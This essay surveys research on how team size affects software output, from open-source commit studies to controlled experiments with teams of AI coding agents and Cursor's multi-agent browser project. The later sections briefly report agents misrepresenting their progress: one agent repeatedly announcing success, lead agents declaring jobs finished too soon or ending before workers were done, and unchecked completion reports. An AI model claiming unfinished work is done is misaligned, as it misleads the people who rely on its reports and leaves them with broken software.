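Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of commits in each five-day window with the number of people who made them, and found that commits grew as the number of active developers raised to a power, β. On average β was about 4/3, so doubling the number of active developers multiplied the commits by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, β was about 1.5. The effect was weaker in large projects, and they concluded that it occurs mainly in projects with no more than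 30 to 40 developers.

They proposed two explanations. One is that work prompts more work, as when somebody fixes a mistake in another person's commit or adds a feature that the commit made possible. The other is that a few people do far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

The second explanation does not require people to help each other. Suppose one person in fifty produces 100 times as much as the others, who produce one unit each. About nine in ten groups of five contain no such person and produce one unit per head. A group of a hundred typically contains two and produces about three units per head. The average over all groups of five is also about three, because the few groups with a prolific member produce so much. A typical small group would therefore look unproductive, even though splitting the hundred people into groups of five would not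 reduce their total output.

Counting people and commits over the same five days can also make larger groups look more productive when something else raised both numbers. If two developers make one commit each in a quiet week, and eight developers make four each in the week before a release, the number of people rises fourfold and the number of commits sixteenfold, which gives a β of 2. But the deadline caused both increases, and adding six people to the quiet week might have produced few extra commits.

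Two years later Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found the reverse. They studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 contributors each, and a total of 30,845 contributors and 581,353 commits. They measured output mainly by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the old code into the new. They counted output weekly, but they included in a project's team everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days, because people who stay away longer seldom return.

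Their estimates depended heavily on whether they divided output among the developers active that week or among all team members. Edits per active developer were proportional to team size to the power −0.36, and edits per member to the power −0.86. A team ten times as large would therefore get 44 percent as much from each active developer, but only 14 percent as much from each member. These figures imply that the share of members who commit in a given week would fall to about a third of its previous level. Much of the steeper decline thus comes from members who made no commits that week, rather than from active developers getting less done.

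This matters because membership in an open-source "team" is loose. If ten people work full time on a program and ninety others each send in one small correction during the year, the team has grown from 10 to 100 and output per member has fallen by almost 90 percent, even though the ten may be working as fast as before. Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who had committed only once and still found a decline, but they still counted everyone who had committed twice.

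### Why the studies disagree

Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately excluded small projects. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their own result holds for projects with up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite may hold for larger projects. They also argued that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work.

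Scholtes and colleagues had said that commits must grow at least in proportion to the number of active developers, since everyone who counts as active has made at least one. Maillart and Sornette answered this objection well with a counterexample in which the busiest developer makes 10 commits and each further developer makes fewer. Five people make 32 commits and twenty-five make 86, so five times as many people make only 2.7 times as many commits, although everyone has made at least two. They were wrong, however, to say that people with a single contribution made 40 percent of all contributions in the rival study. Even one commit from each of the 30,845 contributors would make up only about 5 percent of the commits.

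Gote and colleagues, three of whom, including Scholtes, had written the 2016 study, then built a sample that covered all team sizes. Of more than 125 million repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, they found that only 1.4 percent were original, collaborative projects of reasonable length. The rest included "clocks" that recorded a new commit every second. The researchers selected 201 of the usable projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, and measured output in eight ways over periods of 42 weeks.

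Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. The exponents ranged from −0.20 for commits to −0.34 for tokens, the words and symbols that make up code. The corresponding β for total output is between 0.66 and 0.80.

| Study | Who counts as the team | Measure of output | β for total output | Effect of doubling the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | People active in the same 5 days | Commits | About 1.33 | 2.5 times the output |
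| Scholtes and colleagues | People active in the past 295 days | Commits | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | People active in the past 295 days | Characters edited | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| Gote and colleagues | People active in the same 42 weeks | Commits | 0.80 | 1.7 times |
| Gote and colleagues | People active in the same 42 weeks | Tokens | 0.66 | 1.6 times |

Gote and colleagues suspected that the positive result came from mixing unlike projects. In their data, developers who edited the code of many different colleagues produced more, and developers in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues. Suppose that where people work with few colleagues, teams of three produce 10 units per person and teams of six produce 9. Where people work with many, teams of six produce 14 and teams of twelve produce 12. Output per person falls with team size in both groups, but in a sample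 made up mostly of teams of three and teams of twelve, it would appear to rise from 10 to 12.

That rise is an illusion if people work with more colleagues because some projects have a more collaborative style. But if they do so because the team has grown, the rise is a real benefit of growth, and removing it statistically hides part of the effect of a larger team. The same doubt applies to Gote and colleagues' finding that doubling a team cuts output per person by 22 to 30 percent, since that estimate holds fixed the number of colleagues each person works with. Without this adjustment the cut is 13 to 21 percent, which is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to let a team grow.

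Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested the explanation by applying each side's method to the other side's projects. Both the method and the choice of projects affected the results, but the method had the larger effect. They also found a likely bias in each method and tried to remove it.

| Method | Sornette's projects in which output grew faster than the team | Scholtes's projects in which it did |
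|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Gut and Goldman could reproduce Sornette's figures only by leaving out periods in which the relation between people and output was not statistically significant. That removes slopes close to zero and raises the average. Scholtes's method had a problem with the early days of each project. A founder who uploads several years of code appears to have produced it all at once in a team of one, which makes small teams look very productive. Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days to reduce this effect.

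Even after both corrections, output grew faster than the team in 85 percent of all the projects by Sornette's method and in 37 percent by Scholtes's. The different time windows seem likely to explain the remaining gap, though Gut and Goldman did not test this. A five-day count of people rises whenever a project is busy, while a 295-day count includes many people who have hardly any time for the project.

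One way to address the problem is to weight people by how much they do. Gut and Goldman describe a study of small GitHub projects by Murić and colleagues, who calculated an "effective" team size from how evenly the work was spread. The effective size equals the number of people if everyone does the same amount, but is only 1.7 if one person does 90 percent of the work and ten others do 1 percent each. In projects with fewer than 20 contributors, output grew faster than the number of people, though less so above ten. Among teams with the same number of people, however, those with a smaller effective size tended to be more productive. Gut and Goldman compare this arrangement, in which a few people do most of the work and others help occasionally, to Brooks's surgical team.

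### More eyes on the same bugs

Open-source developers answer Brooks with Linus's law, named after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This means that if enough people look at a program, any fault in it will be obvious to someone.

Linus's law is about tasks that need one right answer. If a hundred people read a program and one of them notices a security flaw, their output per person is tiny, but the discovery may be worth far more than their time. Linus's law and the Ringelmann effect can therefore both be true of the same project. Linus's law is also compatible with Brooks's law, since many people can report faults while only a few change the code.

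The open-source productivity studies do not test whether programs with more readers have fewer faults. Maillart and Sornette point out that a security fix may change a single character, which counts as almost nothing in edit distance. A fair test would count the faults that remain in programs of similar size and difficulty but with different numbers of readers. Users report more faults in popular programs, so the test would also have to distinguish faults that exist from faults that somebody has noticed.

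Extra readers help only if their blind spots differ. Repairs may also take longer in large teams. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) examines who changes whose code as a sign of coordination costs. Gote and colleagues report from related work that developers are significantly less productive when they edit other people's code than when they edit their own.

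### An experiment with teams of 1 to 32

Project histories cannot show what would have happened with a different number of people. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people recruited online to 47 teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 members. The task was crisis mapping, in which volunteers sort through social media posts after a disaster and mark the damage on a map for relief agencies. After a short tutorial, each team had one hour to work on the same 1,567 posts about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012.

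To score the maps, the researchers pooled the events each team had reported, checked them and kept 49. A team's score was the harmonic mean of its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, and its recall, the share of the 49 events it found. A team with 80 percent precision and 40 percent recall would score 0.53.

People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, measured by the number of actions they took and how long each kind of action usually lasts. They also chose easier work, spending about half as much time classifying and locating damage and about 50 percent more time discarding irrelevant posts, which takes a single click. This happened even though each person's pay depended on both their own active time and the team's result.

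Larger teams nevertheless made better maps. Scores rose with the total hours worked, even though many members of the large teams complained that their teams were too big to coordinate. The gain from each extra hour seemed to shrink, though the evidence for this was weak. It would probably shrink somewhat even if nobody slacked off, because a team probably finds the obvious events first and no score can exceed 1.

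Mao and colleagues also tested whether team members gained anything by working together. They compared real teams with artificial ones, made by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. Small artificial teams generally scored higher than small real ones, as one would expect if people work harder alone. Among teams of 16 or more, real teams averaged 0.535 and artificial teams 0.348.

Pooling more reports raised the chance that someone had described an event correctly, but it also kept everyone's mistakes. Members of real teams could see and correct each other's reports. This coordination improved the result more than loafing harmed it, which is good evidence against the idea that communication in large groups is mostly waste.

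However, the comparison somewhat favours the real teams, because an organisation that had 16 people work separately would probably review their reports before publishing them. One editor who removed duplicates and obvious errors might recover much of the lost precision. The experiment also included only four teams of each of the three largest sizes, and an hour is too short to show what happens when people depend on each other's work for months.

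The result shows how much the task matters. The posts were easy to share out, newcomers needed little training, and a mistake in one report did not affect the others. The largest teams scored about as well as the 18 to 32 volunteers who had mapped the real typhoon over 12 hours with experienced leaders, though the conditions were not identical. This is not evidence that 32 strangers could write a compiler in a twelfth of the usual time.

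### Commercial projects and fixed goals

Evidence from companies is less consistent. According to Gut and Goldman, Lavazza and colleagues analyzed an industry database that records program size in function points, and most comparisons showed no clear economies or diseconomies of scale. Projects in Java and Visual Basic, and some kinds of enhancement work, showed economies, while projects in PL/I, an older language, showed diseconomies. Lavazza and colleagues discarded more than half of the data because its quality was so uneven.

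Other researchers have looked for a best team size. Gote and colleagues mention a figure of nine people for commercial projects, from a report cited by Rodríguez and colleagues in 2012. Two of their own eight measures gave best sizes of 7 and 19 people, while on the other six, output per person was highest for someone working alone. They warn against taking any of these numbers literally, because output per person changes little near the peak and varies among small teams by a factor of up to 10,000.

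A larger team also seems to help less when the goal is fixed. The schedules in Armel's comparison of commercial projects imply that teams about four times as large produced code only 1.3 times as fast on small programs and 1.06 times as fast on larger ones. Gote and colleagues' estimates imply that an open-source team four times as large produces 2.5 to 3 times as much.

The projects differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that Armel measured speed while Gote and colleagues measured throughput. Four times as many open-source developers can work on four times as many features, and nobody has to wait for all the features to be ready. A company that has promised one particular program has fewer ways to keep everyone busy.

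### What holds across the measures

Of the three main open-source studies, two found that output per person declines in projects with many more than 50 people, while Sornette and colleagues found that the advantage of size fades. For small teams, it is still uncertain whether output per person rises or falls with size, because the result depends on how researchers count people and which projects they choose.

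These estimates also give no sign that total output falls as open-source teams grow, since even the lowest β, 0.14, is above zero. But they measure edits rather than finished work. Gote and colleagues count both adding and removing a function as output, because tidying code is useful. A team therefore gets credit twice if it writes a function and then deletes it because it clashes with a colleague's. If large teams do this more often, their useful output per person falls faster than the estimates suggest.

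Team size is a poor predictor of what one project will achieve. On its own, it explains between 2 and 11 percent of the variation in Gote and colleagues' data. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which set out to repeat the central analyses on ten of the projects with different tools, notes that some of the original data-processing code is missing, making the data harder to check independently.

Better measurements would help more than larger samples. Maillart and Sornette suggest that the true measure of people's input would be the hours they spend on a project, which public records do not contain. A company could record those hours, along with the features that users accept and the faults they later find. It could then give similar lists of independent features to teams of 5, 10 and 20 paid developers, chosen at random, and give other teams of the same sizes a single program whose parts depend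 on each other. If output per person fell in larger teams only when they worked on the single program, the structure of the work would be the main cause. If it fell equally for both kinds of work, loafing would be a better explanation.

Open-source records are becoming harder to use for measuring output per person. Gut and Goldman raise the question of commits made by bots and AI agents, though their own data from before the mid-2010s are largely free of them. One contributor may be directing twenty agents and another none, so the number of names in a project's history is a poor measure of how many workers it has.

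## Controlled tests of teams of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can repeat the same project and change little except the size of the team. They can give identical copies of a model the same starting files and run the job with one, two or five agents, as many times as they can afford.

### Twenty small functions

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws simple graphics. Each job consisted of twenty short functions, each with its own file and a test the agents could run. In the highly parallel version, two functions formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten and the serial version a chain of sixteen, so the parallel fractions were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and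 GPT-5.2, built each team from a single model, and ran every combination five times.

In the first experiment, a computer program divided the functions among the agents before they started and gave each chain to one agent. Speedup followed the order Amdahl's formula predicts, with teams gaining most on the parallel jobs, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. On the parallel jobs, teams were typically 2.19 times as fast as one agent, while the formula's limit is 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall from this limit, and the Claude teams did not fall significantly below it.

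The order of the results is not surprising, because the software did not let an agent claim a function until the earlier ones in its chain were complete. This rule built the ceiling into the test. The experiment is more informative about how far teams fall below that ceiling, and the second experiment shows that this depends heavily on who divides the work.

### Assigned and self-organized work

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and agreed on the division by sending messages. The typical team took about 14 percent longer than one agent working alone.

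| Median over all runs | Assigned tasks | Self-organized |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Self-organizing agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had written, and started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

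Self-organizing teams also sent more messages, and the number rose with team size. They spent more rounds talking without completing anything. One Claude agent said in 13 consecutive rounds, in almost the same words, that it was blocked.

Fixed assignments also have a drawback: a slow agent holds up everyone who needs its work. Agents that chose their own tasks waited less because they could take over tasks a slow teammate had not started. In these jobs, that benefit was much smaller than the losses from collisions and communication.

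The comparison favors assigned work because whoever wrote the assignment program knew all twenty functions and their dependencies, and dividing the work took none of the measured time. In Brooks's example, dividing the work again caused the most delay. On a real project, a human or AI manager has to work out what the parts are before assigning them.

Other choices make the self-organizing teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that still failed. All 91 repeats were for self-organizing teams. The agents also reported when a function was complete, and nobody independently checked that it passed its test, so some of the faster teams may have produced worse programs.

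Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that a manager can make a team of AI agents perform worse. They gave ten agents twelve hours to improve their solutions to a technical problem. Each agent had its own copy of the working files and could post results in a shared forum. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports, the teams scored lower on all three tasks compared, and lower than agents working independently. On a hydrogeology task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5.

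The two results are compatible. The twenty functions had to fit into one program, so agents that chose badly interfered with each other's work. In the forum experiment, every agent worked on a complete solution in its own files, so no agent could overwrite another's work and little work needed assigning. The manager only slowed the spread of findings, like the leader in the earlier example who had to meet a hundred workers one at a time.

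### One budget for one agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team of agents succeeds more often than one agent with the same total budget. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, agents under a manager, agents that debated each other, and a hybrid with both a manager and direct contact between agents. There were 260 combinations of model, task set and structure.

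| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (manager) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (manager) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
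| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and team structures, using a team reduced performance by an average of only 0.3 percent. This average combines large gains and large losses, which Kim and colleagues explain by how well the tasks divide. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

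The fixed budget makes this a strict test. Each agent in a team of three gets roughly a third as many steps as an agent working alone, and every message uses up steps the agent could have spent on the task. This is the right comparison for someone with a fixed amount of money, but it doesn't measure speedup. A company that needs an answer quickly might give each of three agents a full budget.

The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Kim and colleagues report the same average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for every structure, but they also report that single agents had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as hybrid teams. These two reports can't both be correct, because single agents and hybrid teams succeeded almost equally often. If the teams used more tokens, their results are worse than they look.

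#### When one agent is already good

The best-supported finding is that teams help less when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent's success rate was above about 45 percent. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

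Part of the explanation is that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time leaves a team little to add, while the team still has to coordinate. But the exact figure of 45 percent is not very reliable, because it is the ratio of two estimated effects, and the effect of the number of agents was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The office tasks also fit the threshold poorly, since debating teams did slightly better there even though one agent succeeded 63 percent of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not as a universal principle.

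#### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work agents caused by passing mistakes on to each other. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for teams with a manager. A manager can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but the program that combined the independent agents' answers did not compare them.

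Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for single agents. Their failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high, so the factor of 17 does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. After the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, their measure of spreading errors had no significant effect on success. The order of the structures is plausible, but the large factors are a poor guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer.

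#### How much the model explains

Kim and colleagues used all 260 combinations to build a statistical model to predict success. It explained 37 percent of the variation among combinations held back from fitting. A simpler version, with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36 percent, so the sixteen further terms, mostly about coordination, added about one percentage point.

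The full model picked the best of the five structures 87 percent of the time, which is useful for choosing a structure for a familiar kind of task. Predicting success rates on an entirely new kind of task was much harder. These results don't establish a law of team size, especially as most of the teams had only three or four agents. In a separate test of up to nine agents on two Gemini models, the weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one peaked with fewer when its agents debated.

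### The lowest cost per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested larger teams in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They had between 1 and 32 agents use the model Kimi K2 to build eight web applications, including a shop, a library catalog and a birthday reminder. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. For the cinema-booking application, the minimum came at six agents.

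The figure measures tokens used per agent, not delay or quality, so its low point at eight agents does not establish the best team size. Suppose that one agent needs 100,000 tokens for a job, eight agents need 20,000 each and 32 need 30,000 each. The team of eight uses the fewest tokens per agent, but its total is 160,000, more than the single agent uses, and the team of 32 uses 960,000. A team could also lower its figure by adding agents that do nothing. In the experiment too, total tokens rose with every increase in team size. The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight does suggest that coordination was using more tokens, but Wu and colleagues did not report whether the larger teams finished sooner or built better applications.

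The researchers also built a team inspired by Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator divides the work among specialists and limits direct contact between them. On five applications, it completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system that gives agents the roles of a software company. It took 136 seconds, compared with 23.5 for MetaGPT, and used four times as many tokens. The better result may come from the extra computation rather than the team's structure.

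A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, better isolates the effect of the team's structure because the two used similar numbers of tokens. The surgical team completed 85.7 percent and Claude Code 82.0 percent, but the team took an average of 214.5 seconds, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code. Most of the difference in time came from one inventory application. Without it, the averages are 152 seconds for the team and 143 for Claude Code. Five applications are too few to establish either the small gain in quality or the small loss in speed.

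Unlike this coordinator, Brooks's surgeon wrote the program himself. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested a design closer to Brooks's on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. One lead agent used its workers only to explore the program and plan, then wrote and tested the code itself. It scored as well as a lead that also delegated the writing and testing, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the result, while adding programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four.

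On a second benchmark, which gave the agents the program's layout in advance, delegating the writing worked best. This result fits the earlier argument for clean interfaces.

### What the three designs can show

| | Mieczkowski and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of team | 1 to 5 | Mostly 1 to 4, up to 9 in one test | 1 to 32 |
| Models | GPT-5.2 and contemporaries | GPT-5 and contemporaries, and older | Kimi K2 |
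| Total budget | Grows with the team | Intended to be the same for all | Grows with the team |
| Dependencies | Known in advance | Agents have to find them | Fixed roles, parts not specified |
| Main measure | Time | Share of tasks solved | Tokens per agent |

Only Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speedup across a range of team sizes, using jobs that one agent could finish in a short session. Their teams probably lost proportionally more to coordination than teams on long jobs would, because even a brief exchange of messages takes a lot of work compared with writing a function of a few lines. On the other hand, real programs have dependencies that nobody has listed, which could make coordination harder. It would make no sense to combine the three results into one figure for the best team size, because "best" would mean something different in each study.

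### The price of speed

If coordination required no tokens, five agents would each do a fifth of the work and together use no more tokens than one agent. The extra tokens that teams use therefore come from messages, duplicated work and repeated reading of the same material.

On the serial jobs, the assigned teams tested by Mieczkowski and colleagues used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and were 1.13 times as fast. Self-organizing teams used more tokens with each increase in team size, but their speedup did not rise in the same way, and their users would have paid more and waited longer for a result.

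Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) report costs for much larger jobs and newer models in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They used Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and let one agent either work alone or use up to 20 helpers at a time. They took 30 tasks from ProgramBench and 30 from NL2Repo, in which agents build a software library from a written description. Each run ended when the main agent considered the program complete, and hidden tests then scored it.

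| Tasks and model | Minutes, alone / with helpers | Tests passed, alone / with helpers | Cost, alone / with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.6 / 19.3 | 67.7% / 70.6% | $3.02 / $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.3 / 40.2 | 76.2% / 77.4% | $5.69 / $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 18.0 / 24.0 | 69.5% / 71.0% | $1.77 / $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.8 / 52.4 | 79.5% / 84.2% | $5.50 / $14.30 |

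Helpers saved time in two of the four comparisons, at a cost of roughly $60 to $70 per hour saved. That is good value if a well-paid engineer is waiting for the result, but not if the job can run overnight. In the other two, helpers tripled the cost and made the user wait longer. Scores rose slightly in every comparison, but a single agent did as well or better at equal cost.

After five minutes on NL2Repo, agents with helpers had passed 47 percent of the tests, compared with 17 percent for single agents. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules written in parallel count immediately. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no tests pass until an agent has written the file that connects the parts. Main agents with helpers wrote that file later than agents working alone, at a median of 11.6 minutes instead of 9.0.

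Samway and colleagues' teams also scored higher than single agents on ProgramBench, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. In the fastest arrangement, the lead agent could keep working while its workers were busy. With little guidance, such leads often used half-finished results or ended the job before their workers were done, and they scored about six points lower than leads that waited.

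In at least one case, adding an agent saved time without increasing total agent-hours. On a machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 between its sixth and twelfth hours. Two agents sharing a forum gained 5.4 points over a single agent in the first six hours. The pair therefore got further in six hours than one agent did in twelve, a speedup of more than two. A second agent can more than double the speed when the first is stuck, as with the worker who sticks to a slow approach.

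### Whether better models need fewer colleagues

A better model could reduce coordination overhead, for example by dividing work more sensibly and sending fewer useless messages, or it could make a team unnecessary by doing the whole job well alone. Lyu and colleagues ran three generations of one model family on sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, and their results give some idea of which is happening.

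| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Gain from helpers | Cost with helpers, relative to one agent | Time with helpers, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 3.8 times | 30% longer |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 3.9 times | 54% longer |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 2.8 times | 11% shorter |

The gain from adding helpers shrank by two thirds, while helpers still nearly tripled the cost. The newest teams took longer than earlier teams, and they finished sooner than a single agent mainly because the single agent now worked for 67 minutes instead of 32. This looks more like agents needing less help than like coordination becoming cheap, although the relative cost did fall somewhat.

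Much of the gain from adding helpers came from something other than dividing the work. The older single agents tended to stop as soon as their own tests passed. Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to explore the original program thoroughly and check its copy against it. This raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50 percent, while adding helpers raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol already checked its work for longer, and the added sentence did not help it.

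The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. On the ten hard tasks in their random sample, which are among the sixteen, the median gain from helpers rose instead, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task also differed by about seven points on average. These samples are too small to establish how fast the need for a team is falling.

Other evidence suggests that better models have less need of teams on any given task. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with older models, and Wang and colleagues found that teams of a stronger model gained little on tasks that were easy for it but a lot on tasks that were still hard for it. If this holds generally, teams will still be worth their cost as models improve, but on harder tasks. However, Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains from teams on the easier ProgramBench tasks.

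There is less reason to expect coordination to improve by itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing information and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Those models are now old, but the result shows that cooperation does not always improve with general ability. Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the models that failed through lack of skill.

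Newer teams of agents still fail to connect parts written by different agents. When Lyu and colleagues had a team rebuild the interpreter for the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and nine helpers each wrote a library. The team's version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. No agent on the team had written the connection between the core and two of the libraries, and 69 of the 76 tests depended on it. In longer runs on other programs, 2 of 30 team runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

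Very large teams may do worse than medium-sized ones. Wang and colleagues ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and on all four the score fell between 64 agents and 100. Ten separate teams of ten, with the best result chosen at the end, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. The agents copied each other's successes, which helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. The drop in scores resembles the decline after the peak in Gunther's formula, though the cause may be lost variety rather than communication overhead. The evidence is limited, because each large team size had only one to five runs and the agents' forum showed those in the largest teams only part of its index. The model was fairly small, with 27 billion parameters.

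### Copying a half-finished project

One of these studies comes close to testing Brooks's law. Lyu and colleagues took three programs that a single agent had been building for 8 to 12 hours and continued each in several ways. A new team raised the score sooner than a single agent that restarted with an empty context, but it cost 1.3 to 5 times as much, and at equal cost it did no better. Bringing in a team late therefore did not delay progress. The test differs from Brooks's case in that the team took over from the first agent instead of joining it, and the runs had no fixed goal to reach early or late.

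A fuller test would add agents to a team that is already at work. A researcher could stop a project halfway, copy its files and the agents' contexts, and run the rest of it several times from that copy, with the original team, with two more agents, with ten more, and so on. Giving some newcomers a copy of a teammate's full context and others a short brief would show how much copying context reduces ramp-up.

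The measured time should include the period when the agents divide the work, and end when the program passes a fixed share of hidden tests, so that a team can't get a faster time by producing a worse program. The researcher would repeat the experiment early and late in the project, on programs with few and many dependencies, and with teams of 1 to 64 agents. Estimates of the serial fraction and coordination overhead from teams of up to eight should then predict the times of the larger teams. If they don't, the formulas only describe results already known.

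To test whether newer models coordinate more efficiently or just need less coordination, each generation should get tasks that are equally hard for one of its models working alone. If newer teams then use fewer extra tokens and lose less time, coordination has become more efficient. If the losses are the same and only the older, easier tasks no longer benefit from a team, the newer models just no longer need a team for those tasks.

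Controlled tests mainly require repetition. If identical runs differ by seven points, detecting an average gain of two points would take about 150 runs of each arrangement, such as five runs on each of 30 tasks. At the GPT-5.6 Sol prices for ProgramBench, comparing a single agent with a team in this way would cost about $3,600. A trial with human teams would need a similar number of entire software projects.

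## Large software projects built by many AI agents

Most of the controlled tests used jobs that one agent could finish within an hour or so. In 2026, companies put between 16 and about 2,000 agents on single programs for days or weeks. Nobody repeated these projects with smaller teams, so their speedup can't be calculated, but the engineers who ran them described what delayed the agents.

### Cursor's web browser

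Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tried to have agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of its plan and kept stopping to announce success, so the company turned to teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes a first design in which all agents had the same role and kept a shared file of who was doing what. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or failed while holding it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock.

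If waiting was the only loss, the serial fraction was between 30 and 47 percent by Amdahl's formula, and a thousand agents would have done the work of fewer than four. But later designs kept hundreds of agents busy on the same browser, so the lock, rather than the task itself, accounted for most of that serial fraction.

Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser.

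Separating planning from coding helped, but it took several attempts, as Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*. One version had to wait for its slowest worker before each new round of planning. Another gave a single lead agent so many duties that it handed out too few tasks and declared the job finished too soon. In the final version, planners write no code, unlike Brooks's surgeon. They split the job and can pass large pieces to sub-planners, which split them again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the files and talks to no other worker. When it finishes, it sends the planner a note on what it did and what problems it found.

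Lin also removed two checks that made everyone wait. One was an integrator, an agent that reviewed and merged all the work, which kept hundreds of workers waiting. The other was a rule that every commit had to be free of errors, which meant a single typo could stop the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, small errors appeared at a steady rate and other agents soon fixed them. Lin told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak.

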